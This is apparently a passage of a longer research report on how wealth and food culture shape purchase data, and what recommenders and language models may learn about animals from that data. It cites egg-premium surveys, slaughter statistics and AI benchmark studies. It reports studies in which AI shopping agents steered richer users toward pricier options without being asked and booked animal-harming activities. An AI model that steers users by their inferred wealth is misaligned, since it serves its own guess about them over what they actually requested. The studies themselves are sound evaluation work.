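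In Lusk's survey of American egg buyers, households on $60,000 to $79,999 a year would pay about $0.30 more per dozen for the cage-free label than those on less than $20,000, and households on $100,000 to $119,999 would pay about $0.70 more. Across the three higher brackets, the difference seems to drop to $0.30, rise to $1.00 and then fall to zero for households on $160,000 or more. Each of these three brackets held only about 70 to 85 people, so the swings may be noise, but the survey can't show that the richest households would pay more for the label than the poorest.

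The increase is also small compared with the difference in incomes. Respondents who saw no extra information about cages would pay $1.16 on average, so the poorest households would probably pay around $1.00. An increase from there to $1.70 is 70%, while income rises more than fivefold. Under logarithmic utility, households that cared equally about the hens would pay more in proportion to their income. On that assumption, the richer households in Lusk's survey care less about the hens than the poorer ones do, even though they would pay more for them. But the marginal utility of money may fall more slowly than that, and what people would pay for taste may also rise slowly with income.

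*A censored regression analysis of household-level demand for pastured eggs* (Bakhtavoryan, Hovhannisyan and Djidonou, 2023) found that eggs from hens kept on pasture are a luxury in the economic sense, meaning that demand rises by more than 1% when income rises by 1%. The finding comes from the purchase records of a panel of American households. Most households buy few specialist products of this kind, so the researchers modelled separately whether a household bought any pastured eggs and how many it bought.

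Pastured eggs can be a luxury good, meaning that spending on them rises faster than income, even if willingness to pay rises slowly. Suppose they cost $2.00 more than ordinary eggs, and a large group of shoppers would pay $1.90 more. If a small pay rise lifts that figure to $2.10, they all start buying pastured eggs. Sales rise sharply, but the value these shoppers place on the hens' treatment rises by only about a tenth. A system that inferred this value from the number of cartons sold would badly overestimate the change. Expensive wine and good steak can be luxuries too, so classing pastured eggs as a luxury doesn't show that concern for hens grows faster than the taste for nice food.

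Lusk sorted the respondents who saw no extra information into groups with similar preferences. The largest group, 35% of those who gave meaningful answers, would pay $3.13 more for cage-free eggs, but also $2.03 more for an organic label and $1.85 more for a cardboard carton instead of a foam one. Lusk calls this group price insensitive. A dollar seems to matter little to its members, or they give little thought to prices when the purchase is imaginary. Another 31%, whom Lusk calls price conscious, would pay only $0.29 more for the cage-free label.

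Dividing one of a group's premiums by another removes the marginal utility of money. The price-insensitive group would pay 1.5 times as much for the cage-free label as for the organic one, and the price-conscious group 1.7 times as much. By this measure the two groups care roughly equally about the hens, although one would pay eleven times as many dollars as the other. Dividing by the premium for the omega-3 label, a health feature, instead gives ratios of 3.7 and 0.9, and the price-insensitive group seems to care four times as much. These groups aren't income groups, and the estimates are rough: the $3.13 could be anything from $1.18 to $5.07. A developer who tried to correct for wealth this way would have to choose what to compare the cage-free premium with, and the result would depend on that choice.

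It is also unclear whether any of the extra premium that richer buyers pay is for the hens' sake. Among the beliefs that Lusk tested, willingness to pay differed by about $3.06 between people at opposite extremes of belief about which eggs were healthier, and it differed least with beliefs about which hens lived better. How highly people prioritized animal welfare mattered more than their beliefs about the hens' lives. Someone who ranked welfare among the most important things about eggs would pay $2.20 more than someone who ranked it among the least. Demographics, priorities and beliefs together explained only a small share of the variation between buyers.

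### A few people who pay a great deal

Averages in this field often reflect a small number of people. Faunalytics' *Speciesism, Altruism And The Economics Of Animal Welfare* summarises an experiment, published in 2011, in which Lusk and the economist Norwood measured what American adults would pay to improve the lives of 1,000 farm animals. A third would pay nothing, and few of the others would pay more than $3. The average was $57 because a small minority would pay very large sums.

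If 95 people out of 100 would pay $1 each, the other five would have to pay about $1,121 each for the average to reach $57, and they would supply 98% of the money. A system that added up dollars would therefore mostly reflect the views of five people. Using the median instead would value the improvement at $1 and ignore the only people who cared a great deal. The problem is milder in Lusk's egg survey, where the average of $1.16 for the cage-free label is almost four times the median of $0.30, and about a quarter of respondents would pay more than $3.00.

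A handful of people could still determine a valuation after a developer has corrected it for income, because high payers need not be rich. If the $1,121 comes from a teacher on average pay, distributional weights leave it unchanged, and the teacher still counts for more than a thousand indifferent people. That may be right, since a strong conviction arguably should count for more than a weak one, but it's a separate issue from wealth.

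### Households that buy no meat

Refusing to buy meat costs nothing, so it might be a fairer signal of how much buyers value animals than paying a premium. In *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) worked with Carl Meyer and Zach Freitas-Groff to measure how common this is in American grocery data. They used a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 households that scanned their shopping between 2004 and 2020, and trained a classifier on ingredient lists to identify products containing meat or fish. The share of households that bought no meat in a given month rose from 5.0% in 2005 to 6.2% by the end of 2019, and the share that bought no animal products rose from 0.5% to 1.3%.

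Meat-free months were most common in the richest quarter of households. Frank's review would suggest the opposite, but both findings can be true because few households eat no meat and the rest can eat more. Woolley and colleagues found signs of such a split, with meat's share of the grocery basket, by weight, growing by 14.9% among households where it was already high and by only 3.9% among those where it was low.

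The link with income has weakened, though. At the start, the richest quarter of households was 3.3 percentage points more likely than the poorest to go a month without buying meat. By the end of 2019, the gap was 0.9 points. Meat-free months became less common among the richest households and more common among the others, with the strongest increases among younger people and Asian households. A system trained on the older records would learn a stronger link between wealth and avoiding meat than one trained on recent records.

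It's also doubtful how many of these households were avoiding meat on purpose. The records cover packaged groceries but leave out restaurant meals and fresh items without a standard barcode, so a family that buys from the butcher's counter can look vegetarian. Eating out rises with income. Roche and colleagues predict an income elasticity of 1.29 worldwide, though only 0.42 in the Americas. Household size could matter too. Woolley and colleagues ranked households by income per person, which tends to place small households higher, and someone who shops for one is more likely to go a month without buying a packet of meat. When the researchers held the volume of groceries at its 2004 level, much, but not all, of the rise in meat-free months disappeared.

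### Which way wealth weighting pushes

The effect of wealth weighting depends on the animal and on what the system treats as evidence. The table assumes a simple system that counts paying extra for better treatment as a sign of concern for animals, and buying meat or ordinary eggs as a sign of a lack of concern.

| Purchase | What happens as income rises | Effect of giving richer buyers more weight |
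|---|---|---|
| Cage-free and pastured eggs | Buyers pay more, at least up to high incomes | Hens' treatment seems to matter more |
| Ordinary eggs | Countries use more laying hens | Hens seem to matter slightly less |
| Chicken meat | Countries use many more chickens | Chickens seem to matter less |
| Pork | Countries use slightly more pigs | Pigs seem to matter slightly less |
| Beef | Gallet finds a strong rise, Olsson and Alexandrie none | Unclear |
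| Lamb and mutton | Gallet finds a rise, Schroeder and colleagues an eventual fall | Unclear |
| No meat in a month | More common among richer Americans, but the gap is closing | Animals seem to matter slightly more, if the system notices absences |

A system that infers the value of animals from purchase data could conclude that wealthy people value a hen that lays eggs and disregard a chicken raised for meat, though both are the same species. The contrast would come from what shops sell and what researchers have studied. The evidence on income and premiums is mostly about eggs, and extending it to pigs or cattle would be a guess. There is hardly any evidence on fish, even though Olsson and Alexandrie cite an estimate that farms kill between 37 and 120 billion of them a year.

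A model that didn't equate meat eating with indifference to animals would be better, but building it would require knowing whether richer people give animals more weight relative to taste, and none of these studies measures that. Researchers could try to measure it by following the same households as their incomes change and comparing how fast they take up eggs from better-treated hens with how fast they take up foods that cost more only because they taste better. Until someone does this, we won't know whether weighting buyers by wealth raises or lowers the value of animals relative to taste.

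The answer may also differ between food cultures. Olsson and Alexandrie cite York and Gossard's comparison of 132 countries, which found that an extra $1,000 of income per person was associated with 1.7 kilograms more meat a year in Africa, 2.7 in Western countries and 4.0 in the Middle East, but with no significant change in Asia. A correction for income that a developer fitted to American shoppers could therefore be badly wrong for Asian shoppers.

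## Which food cultures dominate purchase data

A food culture dominates purchase data when its purchases make up a large share of the money, volume or number of records. Which country dominates depends on the measure. American households spend the most money, China produces the most meat, and India has the most people but only a small share of the money or the meat. An AI system would therefore learn mainly from Americans if it added up dollars, and more from people in China if it added up kilograms.

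### Five countries compared

The table gives each country's percentage of the world total.

| Country | People | Household spending | Meat by weight | Land animals slaughtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 33 | 13 | 12 |
| China | 17 | 12 | 26 | 21 |
| India | 18 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Brazil | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each figure is the country's total divided by the world's. The United Nations estimates that the world had about 8.16 billion people in 2024, including 1.45 billion in India, 1.42 billion in China, 345 million in the United States, 233 million in Nigeria and 212 million in Brazil.

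World household spending, on food and everything else, was $60.3 trillion in 2023, according to the World Bank. Household spending was $22.5 trillion in the United States in 2026, and $7.5 trillion in China, $2.4 trillion in India and $1.4 trillion in Brazil in 2024. Dividing the American figure by the 2023 world total gives 37%, which is too high because world spending has grown since then. If it grew by 4% a year, the American share is 33%, and the other countries' shares barely change. For Nigeria, CEIC's *Nigeria Private Consumption Expenditure* gives $30.0 billion and $32.9 billion for the last two quarters of 2024, or, at that rate, about $126 billion a year.

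The world produced 361 million tonnes of meat in 2022, according to United Nations figures. China produced 92.9 million tonnes, the United States 47.5 million, Brazil 30.4 million and India 10.6 million. World output reached 374 million tonnes in 2024, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). Nigeria's output was roughly 1.6 million tonnes, an estimate based on Intelpoint's *More chickens are killed for meat than any other animal in Nigeria*, which gives the number of animals of each species in 2023 and 292,000 tonnes for goat meat. The estimate assumes 1 kilogram of meat per chicken, 11 per sheep, 45 per pig and 120 per cow.

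The food news site Green Queen reports 16.86 billion land animals slaughtered in China, 9.73 billion in the United States and 6.37 billion in Brazil. Its 2021 figures for the main species add up to about 80.7 billion worldwide. *Livestock Production Statistics of India* (Singh, 2025) lists 3.39 billion poultry and 245 million other animals for 2024–25. Together, these are 4% of the 87.9 billion land animals that Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports for 2024. Nigeria slaughtered 324 million chickens and 59 million goats, sheep, pigs and cattle.

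The figures come from slightly different years, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the large gaps are reliable. The average American spends more than 100 times as many dollars as the average Nigerian, so would have that much more influence on a system that adds up dollars across all purchases.

The exchange rate used to compare spending also affects each country's share. A rupee buys more food in India than its dollar value would buy in the United States. Adjusting for local prices lowers the American share of world spending to about a fifth and raises China's to 14% and India's to 10%. A developer who converts prices into dollars at the market rate gives Indian shoppers less than half the influence they would have after that adjustment.

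### India has many people and little meat

India has 18% of the world's people but accounts for about 3% of its meat. Singh's figure for India is 7.5 kilograms of meat per person a year, about a sixth of the world average of 46 kilograms in the FAO's forecast for 2025. Vegetarianism explains only part of this gap, since most Indian adults eat meat at least sometimes. Even if a dataset recorded every kilogram of meat bought worldwide, Indian buyers would account for only a small share of it.

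India produces 248 million tonnes of milk a year, a quarter of the world's total, and ranks second for egg production. Milk makes up 64% of the value of its livestock output, compared with 25% for meat and 3.5% for eggs. So if a system tried to learn how people value dairy cows and buffaloes from the volume of milk they buy, India would be the dominant food culture.

Including fish would also raise India's share. The country produced 17.4 million tonnes of fish in 2023, compared with 10.5 million tonnes of meat. The table omits fish because official statistics record them by weight, not by number.

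Food cultures also vary within a country. Singh reports 28.8 kilograms of meat per person in the Indian state of Telangana, almost four times the national average. Some of that meat may go to buyers in other states, but a developer who knew only that a purchase came from India would miss large regional differences.

### China and the world's pigs

The Irish Farmers Journal's *Pigs and poultry driving global meat production* reports that the world produced 129 million tonnes of pig meat in 2025, half of it in China. The FAO forecasts that only about 8% of pig meat is traded internationally, so most of China's pork is sold in China. Knoema's *Number of slaughtered poultry birds for meat* puts China's share of the poultry slaughtered in 2022 at 19%, which is much closer to its share of the world's population.

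A system that pooled the world's purchases by weight would therefore base its valuation of pigs largely on purchases in China, and its valuation of chickens on a wider mix of countries. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese buyers care 0.6 times as much about a pig's treatment as about the taste of pork, and everyone else cares 0.2 times as much. The average is 0.40 when weighted by the amount of pork bought, but about 0.27 when weighted by population. The choice of weighting would change the system's value for pigs even though nobody's view of them had changed, and correcting for income would not remove the difference.

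### Animals killed for buyers abroad

Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* warns that its slaughter figures show where animals are killed, which may not be where they are eaten. Only about 11% of the world's meat is exported, so the difference between slaughter and consumption is modest for most countries, but it is large for some animals.

India produces about 43% of the world's buffalo meat, or roughly 1.9 million tonnes. It exported 1.25 million tonnes in 2024–25, which is at least 65% of production. The true share is probably higher, because the production figure includes bones and exporters usually remove them. Using India's buffalo slaughter to infer what Indians think of buffaloes would therefore mostly measure demand in other countries.

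Brazil exported 2.55 million tonnes of beef in 2024, and 52% of it went to China, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil sets record for egg production and livestock slaughter* (2025). The article also describes a study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute, which found that foreign demand had pushed up meat prices in Brazil. If a Brazilian family then bought less beef, a system that ignored prices could wrongly infer that the family cared more about cattle, when Chinese demand had helped raise the price.

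Exports probably also explain some of the odder national figures. Faunalytics finds that New Zealand slaughters almost one cow per inhabitant each year and Denmark about 2.4 pigs, more than their residents could plausibly eat.

### Which purchases leave a record

Purchase data cover much less than the slaughter statistics in the table, which in principle include animals that people kill for their own use. However, Our World in Data notes that some countries report only meat that reaches the market or passes inspection.

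Scanner panels give the most detail. Households scan the barcodes of what they bring home, so researchers can see the product, its price and who bought it. But the panel that Woolley and colleagues used misses restaurant meals and meat from the butcher's counter. Online orders list each item and link it to an account, but they cover only people who buy food online. Card payments cover more shops but usually show only the total.

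Traders in wet markets sell fresh meat and fish, and sometimes live animals. Buyers often pay cash for unlabelled cuts, so no barcode scan or card payment records the sale. A family that raises a goat and eats it makes no purchase. The family may have firm views about goats, but it never faced a price, so researchers can't use market data to estimate how much it values them.

It is hard to estimate how much meat goes unrecorded, but Indian figures give some idea. According to Singh, 8% of poultry meat and about 25% of buffalo meat is processed. Processed meat is not the same as recorded meat, since a supermarket can put a barcode on a fresh chicken and a trader can sell a frozen one for cash. But if the two roughly coincided, scanner data would miss more than 90% of India's chicken.

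Singh also counts about 25,000 small meat shops. India has about 9.2 million tonnes of meat a year after exports. If all of it went through those shops, each would sell about a tonne a day, which is a lot for a small shop. Restaurants and larger stores take some of the meat, but much of it probably passes through stalls missing from the count.

The closest comparison in the United States is cash, which people in the poorest households used for about 23% of their payments and people in the richest for 9%, according to the Federal Reserve's payment survey. These figures cover all payments, so the share for meat could differ, but most American purchases evidently leave some electronic trace.

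Gaps this large could matter more than the differences in the table. If 80% of American meat and 8% of Indian meat left an itemised record, the United States would have about 45 times as much meat in the data as India, though it produces only about 4.5 times as much. The Indian records would also be a skewed sample, and reweighting them wouldn't add the people who buy chicken from stalls, who are likely to be poorer and less urban than those who buy it packaged in a supermarket.

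The coverage of purchase data also changes over time. *Meat*, a chapter of forecasts to 2035 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes pig farming in Korea, the Philippines and Viet Nam as shifting from backyards to commercial farms. As that happens, more pork passes through shops, and recorded purchases can rise even if people eat no more of it. The OECD also expects middle-income countries to account for about 76% of the growth in meat eating, so a system trained on old purchases would become less accurate about who buys the world's meat.

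### Counting animals, kilograms or dollars

The choice of unit affects which animals, as well as which countries, dominate the data. The next table compares poultry, pigs and cattle. The 2022 count for poultry comes from Knoema, and those for pigs and cattle are scaled up to a year from Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. The weights come from the FAO's forecast for 2025. The prices are invented: $4 a kilogram for poultry, $5 for pork and $10 for beef.

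| Animal | Share of animals | Share of meat by weight | Share of spending at invented prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens and other poultry | 98% | 43% | 30% |
| Pigs | 2% | 35% | 31% |
| Cattle | 0.4% | 22% | 38% |

Poultry's share falls by more than two-thirds when the unit is money, and a single chicken accounts for very little spending. A chicken yields about 1.9 kilograms of meat, worth less than $8 at these prices, while a cow yields more than 200 kilograms, worth over $2,000. If a system measured how much an animal matters by the spending on its meat, one cow would count for more than 250 chickens, mostly because cows are much bigger.

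Counting records instead of dollars would still give each cow more weight than each chicken. If meat is sold in half-kilogram packs, the 200 kilograms of beef from one cow would appear in 400 purchases and the meat from one chicken in about four, so each cow would have roughly 100 times as many records. To count animals, a developer would have to convert each pack into a fraction of an animal.

That conversion is harder for fish. Fishcount, a group that estimates fish numbers, puts the annual catch of wild fish at up to 2 trillion and the number of farmed fish killed at 124 billion, according to the advocacy outlet Plant Based News. The farmed fish alone would outnumber all the land animals slaughtered in a year. But a receipt for a tin of sardines doesn't show how many fish were in it, and a kilogram of fish could be part of one tuna or dozens of anchovies. A system can't determine how many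 animals a purchase involved without the species and typical size, and the fish people kill in the greatest numbers are probably the small, cheap ones.

### Wealth and dominance are separate

China is a middle-income country, but its buyers dominate the world's pork purchases. Brazil, also middle-income, has 3% of the world's people and produces 8% of its meat, though it exports much of that meat. In 2016, Brazil slaughtered 30 land animals per person, the United States 29, China 10 and India 2, according to Muckerman, Smith and Greig (2018) in *Trends in Meat Production*. Myanmar also slaughtered 29 per person, though it is far poorer than the United States.

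In purchase data, a small rich country can carry as much weight as a much larger poor one, or more. Denmark has about 6 million people, and its households spend around $185 billion a year, more than the $126 billion spent by Nigeria's 233 million. If each Dane also made 40 electronic payments a month and each Nigerian made one, the two countries would produce about the same number of records.

Correcting for income therefore doesn't correct for culture. A developer who gave more weight to poorer shoppers in American purchase records would get closer to the values of poorer Americans, but would still learn nothing about how people in Nigeria value goats.

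## What today's AI systems learn about animals, and from whom

Online shops and payment companies train AI systems on purchase records, mostly to predict what a customer will buy next or to catch fraud. People who want to know whether it's wrong to cage a hen are more likely to ask a chatbot, which runs on a general language model trained mainly on text. At present, purchases probably affect which eggs a shop suggests more than they affect what a chatbot writes about hens. Shopping agents combine the two kinds of system, using language models to search for products and recommend or buy them.

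### Recommenders and payment models

*T-REX* (Mokhtari, Asif and Zubatiy, 2026) describes a recommender for Amazon's online grocery business that uses a customer's past baskets to predict which kinds of product will be in the next one. The developers trained it on about 900,000 shopping sessions by 85,000 customers, each with at least three sessions. They first sorted 29,000 products into 35 categories, such as dairy and produce, and later used 280 narrower ones. The model receives each product's category, but not its price or any other feature. It therefore can't learn what anyone would pay for cage-free eggs, and it can't distinguish them from caged eggs unless the two are in different categories.

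*CASE* (Cao, Korpeoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a Walmart recommender on tens of millions of users. The recommender tracks individual products. For each product a customer has bought, it receives a calendar of the days they bought it, and it ranks those products by how likely the customer is to buy them again. It could learn that a household always buys free-range eggs, but it uses no prices and never suggests anything the household hasn't bought before. If the household skips eggs one week, training counts that as a negative example, whatever the reason.

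Both systems make a separate prediction for each customer, so rich customers don't outweigh poor ones as they would if a system added up dollars. Other people's habits still affect the predictions, especially for customers who leave few records. Mokhtari and colleagues compared their model with a simple count of what each customer had bought most often. For customers with at least eight to ten earlier sessions, the two did about equally well. For baskets of fewer than five items, the model did 30% better, because it could draw on patterns from the wider customer base. Someone who rarely buys food online may therefore get suggestions based more on the habits of people who often do.

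Each retailer also learns from its own customers. China's dominance of the world's pork purchases doesn't affect a model that Walmart trains on its own sales. Global shares of spending and meat would matter only if someone pooled many companies' records.

Payment companies come closest to having such a pool. Visa handles more than 300 billion transactions a year in over 200 countries, according to *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model that predicts the details of a cardholder's next payment, which Visa's researchers tested for detecting abnormal payments and improving recommendations. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a similar model that Ant International, a payments company, trained mainly on its own records to detect risky payments. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, reports training on six billion card transactions.

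Visa's model learns from details such as the merchant and the amount, but not from the items bought. It could learn that someone goes to a steakhouse every Friday, but little about how they think farmers should treat cattle.

### Language models that learn from shoppers

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a language model to design a separate storefront for each customer. According to *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the customer's purchase history and dietary preferences and writes themes for the page, such as ingredients for weeknight meals. A second step turns the themes into search terms. In the first live tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 did both jobs. A household that avoids meat can get a page that suits it, but its records are only an input, so they don't change how GPT-5 treats the subject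 of meat with anyone else.

JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, uses purchases to train the language model itself. The method in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) first selects conversations that ended in a purchase. The agent writes a ranked list of products, and its reward depends on where it placed the one the customer bought: 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and nothing for lower places. The size of the reward doesn't depend on the product's price, and it depends on how an animal lived only where this affected what the customer bought. Customers who considered buying chicken but bought nothing are missing from this stage, as they are from most supermarket sales data.

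The second stage uses what customers write, including in conversations that led to no sale. These messages can include reasons that receipts never record, such as when a customer rejects a carton of eggs because the hens lived in cages. The developers use another language model to find such complaints and corrections, then train the agent to answer as it would have if it had known them in advance. They discard cases in which the customer changes the subject or gives up, so the agent learns nothing from a vegetarian who leaves without explanation.

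Amazon researchers have also worked on imitating shoppers. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to predict a person's next action on a shopping website, along with a reason for it. If a company used such simulated shoppers instead of real ones, any mistake about why people buy cheap eggs would carry over into its research.

### What general language models learn from

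OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, material from partner organisations, conversations with users of its products, text generated by other AI models, and examples written by professionals. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The summary doesn't mention purchase records, but they could be among the private third-party datasets, which OpenAI describes only as covering a diverse set of domains. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a document that accompanies the model, is less detailed. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and AI-generated data.

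If text is the main source, the people who write the most have the most influence. A vegan who buys no eggs may write a great deal about hens, while millions of people who buy eggs every week write nothing about them. OpenAI describes its data as multilingual with strong English coverage. Poorer people are less likely to be online, so wealth still affects whose views the data contain, but spending more doesn't directly increase a person's influence.

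AI companies can also change how a model treats animals without changing what the public has written about them. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a post by the developers of a test called ANIMA, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on considering animals' welfare, although Opus 4.5 had scored worst. ANIMA's developers think this is because Anthropic added an instruction about not harming animals to its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, they added 3,000 AI-written examples to the training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had learned from trillions of words. Its score rose from 0.555, the lowest of the models they compared, to 0.723, the highest.

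### What models condemn and what people buy

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested what language models have learned about animals. Their benchmark, SpeciesismBench, contains 1,003 first-person statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. In one, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements, and reviewers checked them. The set covers 44 species and reflects attitudes common in the English-speaking West, so it leaves out dogs and cats, which people there usually treat better.

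The researchers asked 17 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the most statements wrong, at 53%, while three versions of Claude Sonnet ranged from 19% to 30%. More capable models didn't consistently label more statements wrong. The newest models tested date from May 2025, so later ones may differ.

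The results varied with how people use the animals:

| Use of animals | Number of statements | Share judged morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 536 | 28% |
| Leather | 100 | 30% |
| Hunting | 119 | 38% |
| Fur | 102 | 49% |

This resembles ordinary consumer behaviour. Nearly everyone in Western countries buys meat and leather, and few people buy fur, so a system that treated buying as approval would probably rank these products in much the same order. But the resemblance doesn't show that the models learned from purchases. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that fur also faces stricter laws and more public criticism than meat in Western countries, and a model could learn that from newspapers. Fur sales are low partly because fur is expensive and unnecessary in most winters, so they aren't good evidence of moral objection either.

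The percentages also don't show how much taste, warmth or money a model would trade for an animal's welfare. A person who buys bacon every week might still agree that eating pigs is wrong. Differences between species are hard to interpret. Models judged 69% of the statements about rabbits wrong but only 27% of those about sheep, and the gap could partly reflect what people use each animal for.

In another part of the study, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, they went along with the sentence 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Spending on pets would also place dogs far above pigs, so purchases and text give the same ranking here. A case where they differ would be a more informative test. British shoppers said they would pay about twice as much for organic chicken as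 their purchases implied, so researchers could ask a model what the organic label is worth and see which figure its answer is closer to.

Seven models expressed less speciesist attitudes than Americans on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to the cognitive abilities they associate with humans. When the researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as equally capable, the models didn't favour either.

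### Agents that book bullfights

A model's statements about animals may not match its choices when it spends a user's money. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to search for and buy tickets in 13 invented travel scenarios. Each scenario offered six to eight activities, at least one of which harmed animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, an elephant ride in Thailand or a marine park in Orlando. The user asked for something exciting and didn't mention animals. They varied the prices, ratings and order of the options and ran each version three times, for a total of 156 trials per model.

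Claude Opus 4.8 avoided activities that harmed animals in 64.7% of trials. The other nine models avoided them in 19% to 40% of trials, and GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored lowest. An agent picking at random would have scored 65%, since about two-thirds of the options harmed no animals.

Random choice is a poor comparison, though, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the user's request best. An agent that only followed the request would score close to zero. Even a score of 19% could therefore reflect some concern for animals, and a human travel agent might do no better. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human results for comparison. The experiment does show that, for most of the models, a closer match to the request usually outweighed any concern for animals.

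The models avoided activities harmful to animals far more often, by 48 percentage points on average, when the researchers told them that they worked for a travel company that favoured experiences good for people, animals and places. Claude Opus 4.8's avoidance rate reached 94%. The instructions didn't specify which activities to avoid, so the models could evidently identify the harmful ones, but how much weight they gave to the harm depended on the company they were told they worked for.

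The results also differed widely between activities. Models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided the Orlando marine park only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Brazilek and colleagues compared these rates with how much news articles, Wikipedia pages and web searches about each activity focused on animal welfare. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. This correlation is based on only 13 activities, but it fits the idea that models learn from what people write.

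The share of writing about an activity that discussed welfare predicted the results better than the total amount of writing about welfare. Critics have written a lot about marine parks, but there is even more text to help people book a visit. Spending may therefore influence language models indirectly. Popular attractions earn money, and their owners, travel sites and visitors publish many pages that treat a visit as a normal day out. The same could be true of meat, through recipes and restaurant reviews.

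### Tests across languages, countries and diets

There is little evidence on whether models give different answers about animals to people from different food cultures. SpeciesismBench covers only the English language and Western attitudes. The travel scenarios are set in several countries, but the requests are all in English. Each country also has different activities, so the effect of the country can't be separated from the effect of the activity.

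The ANIMA developers found that models scored significantly lower when the questions weren't in English and when an animal's welfare conflicted with a cultural practice. Many models' answers put respect for the culture ahead of discussing the animal. The Faunalytics post gives no figures and doesn't break the results down by language, so readers can't tell from it whether a model treats pigs differently in Arabic and in German.

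Evidence on moral questions in general suggests that translating a question into a local language wouldn't, by itself, reveal much about local views. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* that changing the language substantially changed the moral judgments of 13 open models. But the models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of the other language being tested.

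None of these tests varies the user's diet. Researchers could ask a model the same question about a hen with the user described as a vegan, as someone who keeps chickens, and as someone who eats chicken every day. If the answers differed, the model's judgment would depend partly on what the user seemed to want to hear.

### How recommendations change later purchases

Personal agents can also adjust their recommendations to a user's apparent wealth. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 models that could look up an invented user's profile or read their emails before recommending flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The requests and the 200 options were the same for rich and poor users. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with a gap of $198 for flights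 and $284 a month for insurance.

Some of the price gap between rich and poor users remained when they asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shrank to about $20. Setting a maximum price nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models. When users gave no such instructions, the study can't show that the more expensive recommendation was a mistake, because a richer person may well prefer a better seat.

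The experiment didn't involve food, and an agent might behave differently when the price difference is only a dollar or two. If it did the same with groceries, it would change the data that later systems learn from. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1.50 more than caged ones, and 30% of shoppers, rich and poor alike, would choose them unprompted. An agent lists the cage-free carton first for rich shoppers and the caged one first for poor shoppers. If 20% of each group accept the first suggestion, 44% of the rich and 24% of the poor will buy cage-free eggs.

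A developer who then fits a choice model to these sales will conclude that the rich care more about hens. Suppose a dollar matters equally to everyone and counts as one unit in the model. At the original 30%, the estimated willingness to pay is $0.65 in both groups. After the agent's suggestions, it is $1.26 for the rich and $0.35 for the poor, although nobody's concern for hens has changed. The gap wouldn't keep growing on its own, but each new batch of sales would seem to confirm the agent's guess. The agent might also steer richer shoppers to more expensive steak, so its suggestions could raise or lower the estimated value of animals.

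Recommendations already change what people buy. In Instacart's live test, customers added 2.7% more items to their carts per page view with the new storefront. Mokhtari and colleagues also report higher sales from Amazon's recommender. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different AI models, given the same products, produced very different market shares. If agents do much of the shopping, a software update could shift egg sales. Under JD.com's method, the agent learns from purchases that its own suggestions helped bring about.

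Hasani and colleagues warn that a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one can favour common themes over unusual interests. For food, this could mean that a system shows fewer plant-based products to people who might have bought them, then records little demand for those products. Developers could limit such effects by recording what each shopper saw and randomising the product order for a small share of shoppers. Without these steps, they can't separate shoppers' preferences from the effects of what the system showed them.

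### Present systems and possible ones

The worry about purchase data is that a system will learn from what people buy and then use what it learned to decide how much animals matter. Today's recommenders do the first. They may increase sales of chicken or cage-free eggs, and so affect animals, but they don't weigh a hen's interests against anyone else's. General language models come closer to the second, since people ask them for moral advice and let them make bookings. But as far as their developers' documents show, they learn about animals mostly from text and the developers' own instructions.

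A system that does both is possible with existing methods. JD.com's agent is already a language model trained partly on purchases, and a company could use the same method on an assistant that also plans meals for schools or advises farmers. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the agent's recommendations and answers but did not test its judgments about animals, so it is unknown whether rewards for predicting sales would change such a model's moral judgments. Developers could find out with little effort by running SpeciesismBench before and after the purchase training. If learning from sales makes a model more accepting of how people treat animals, it should rate fewer of the benchmark's statements as morally wrong afterwards.

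## Food taboos and whether they should count

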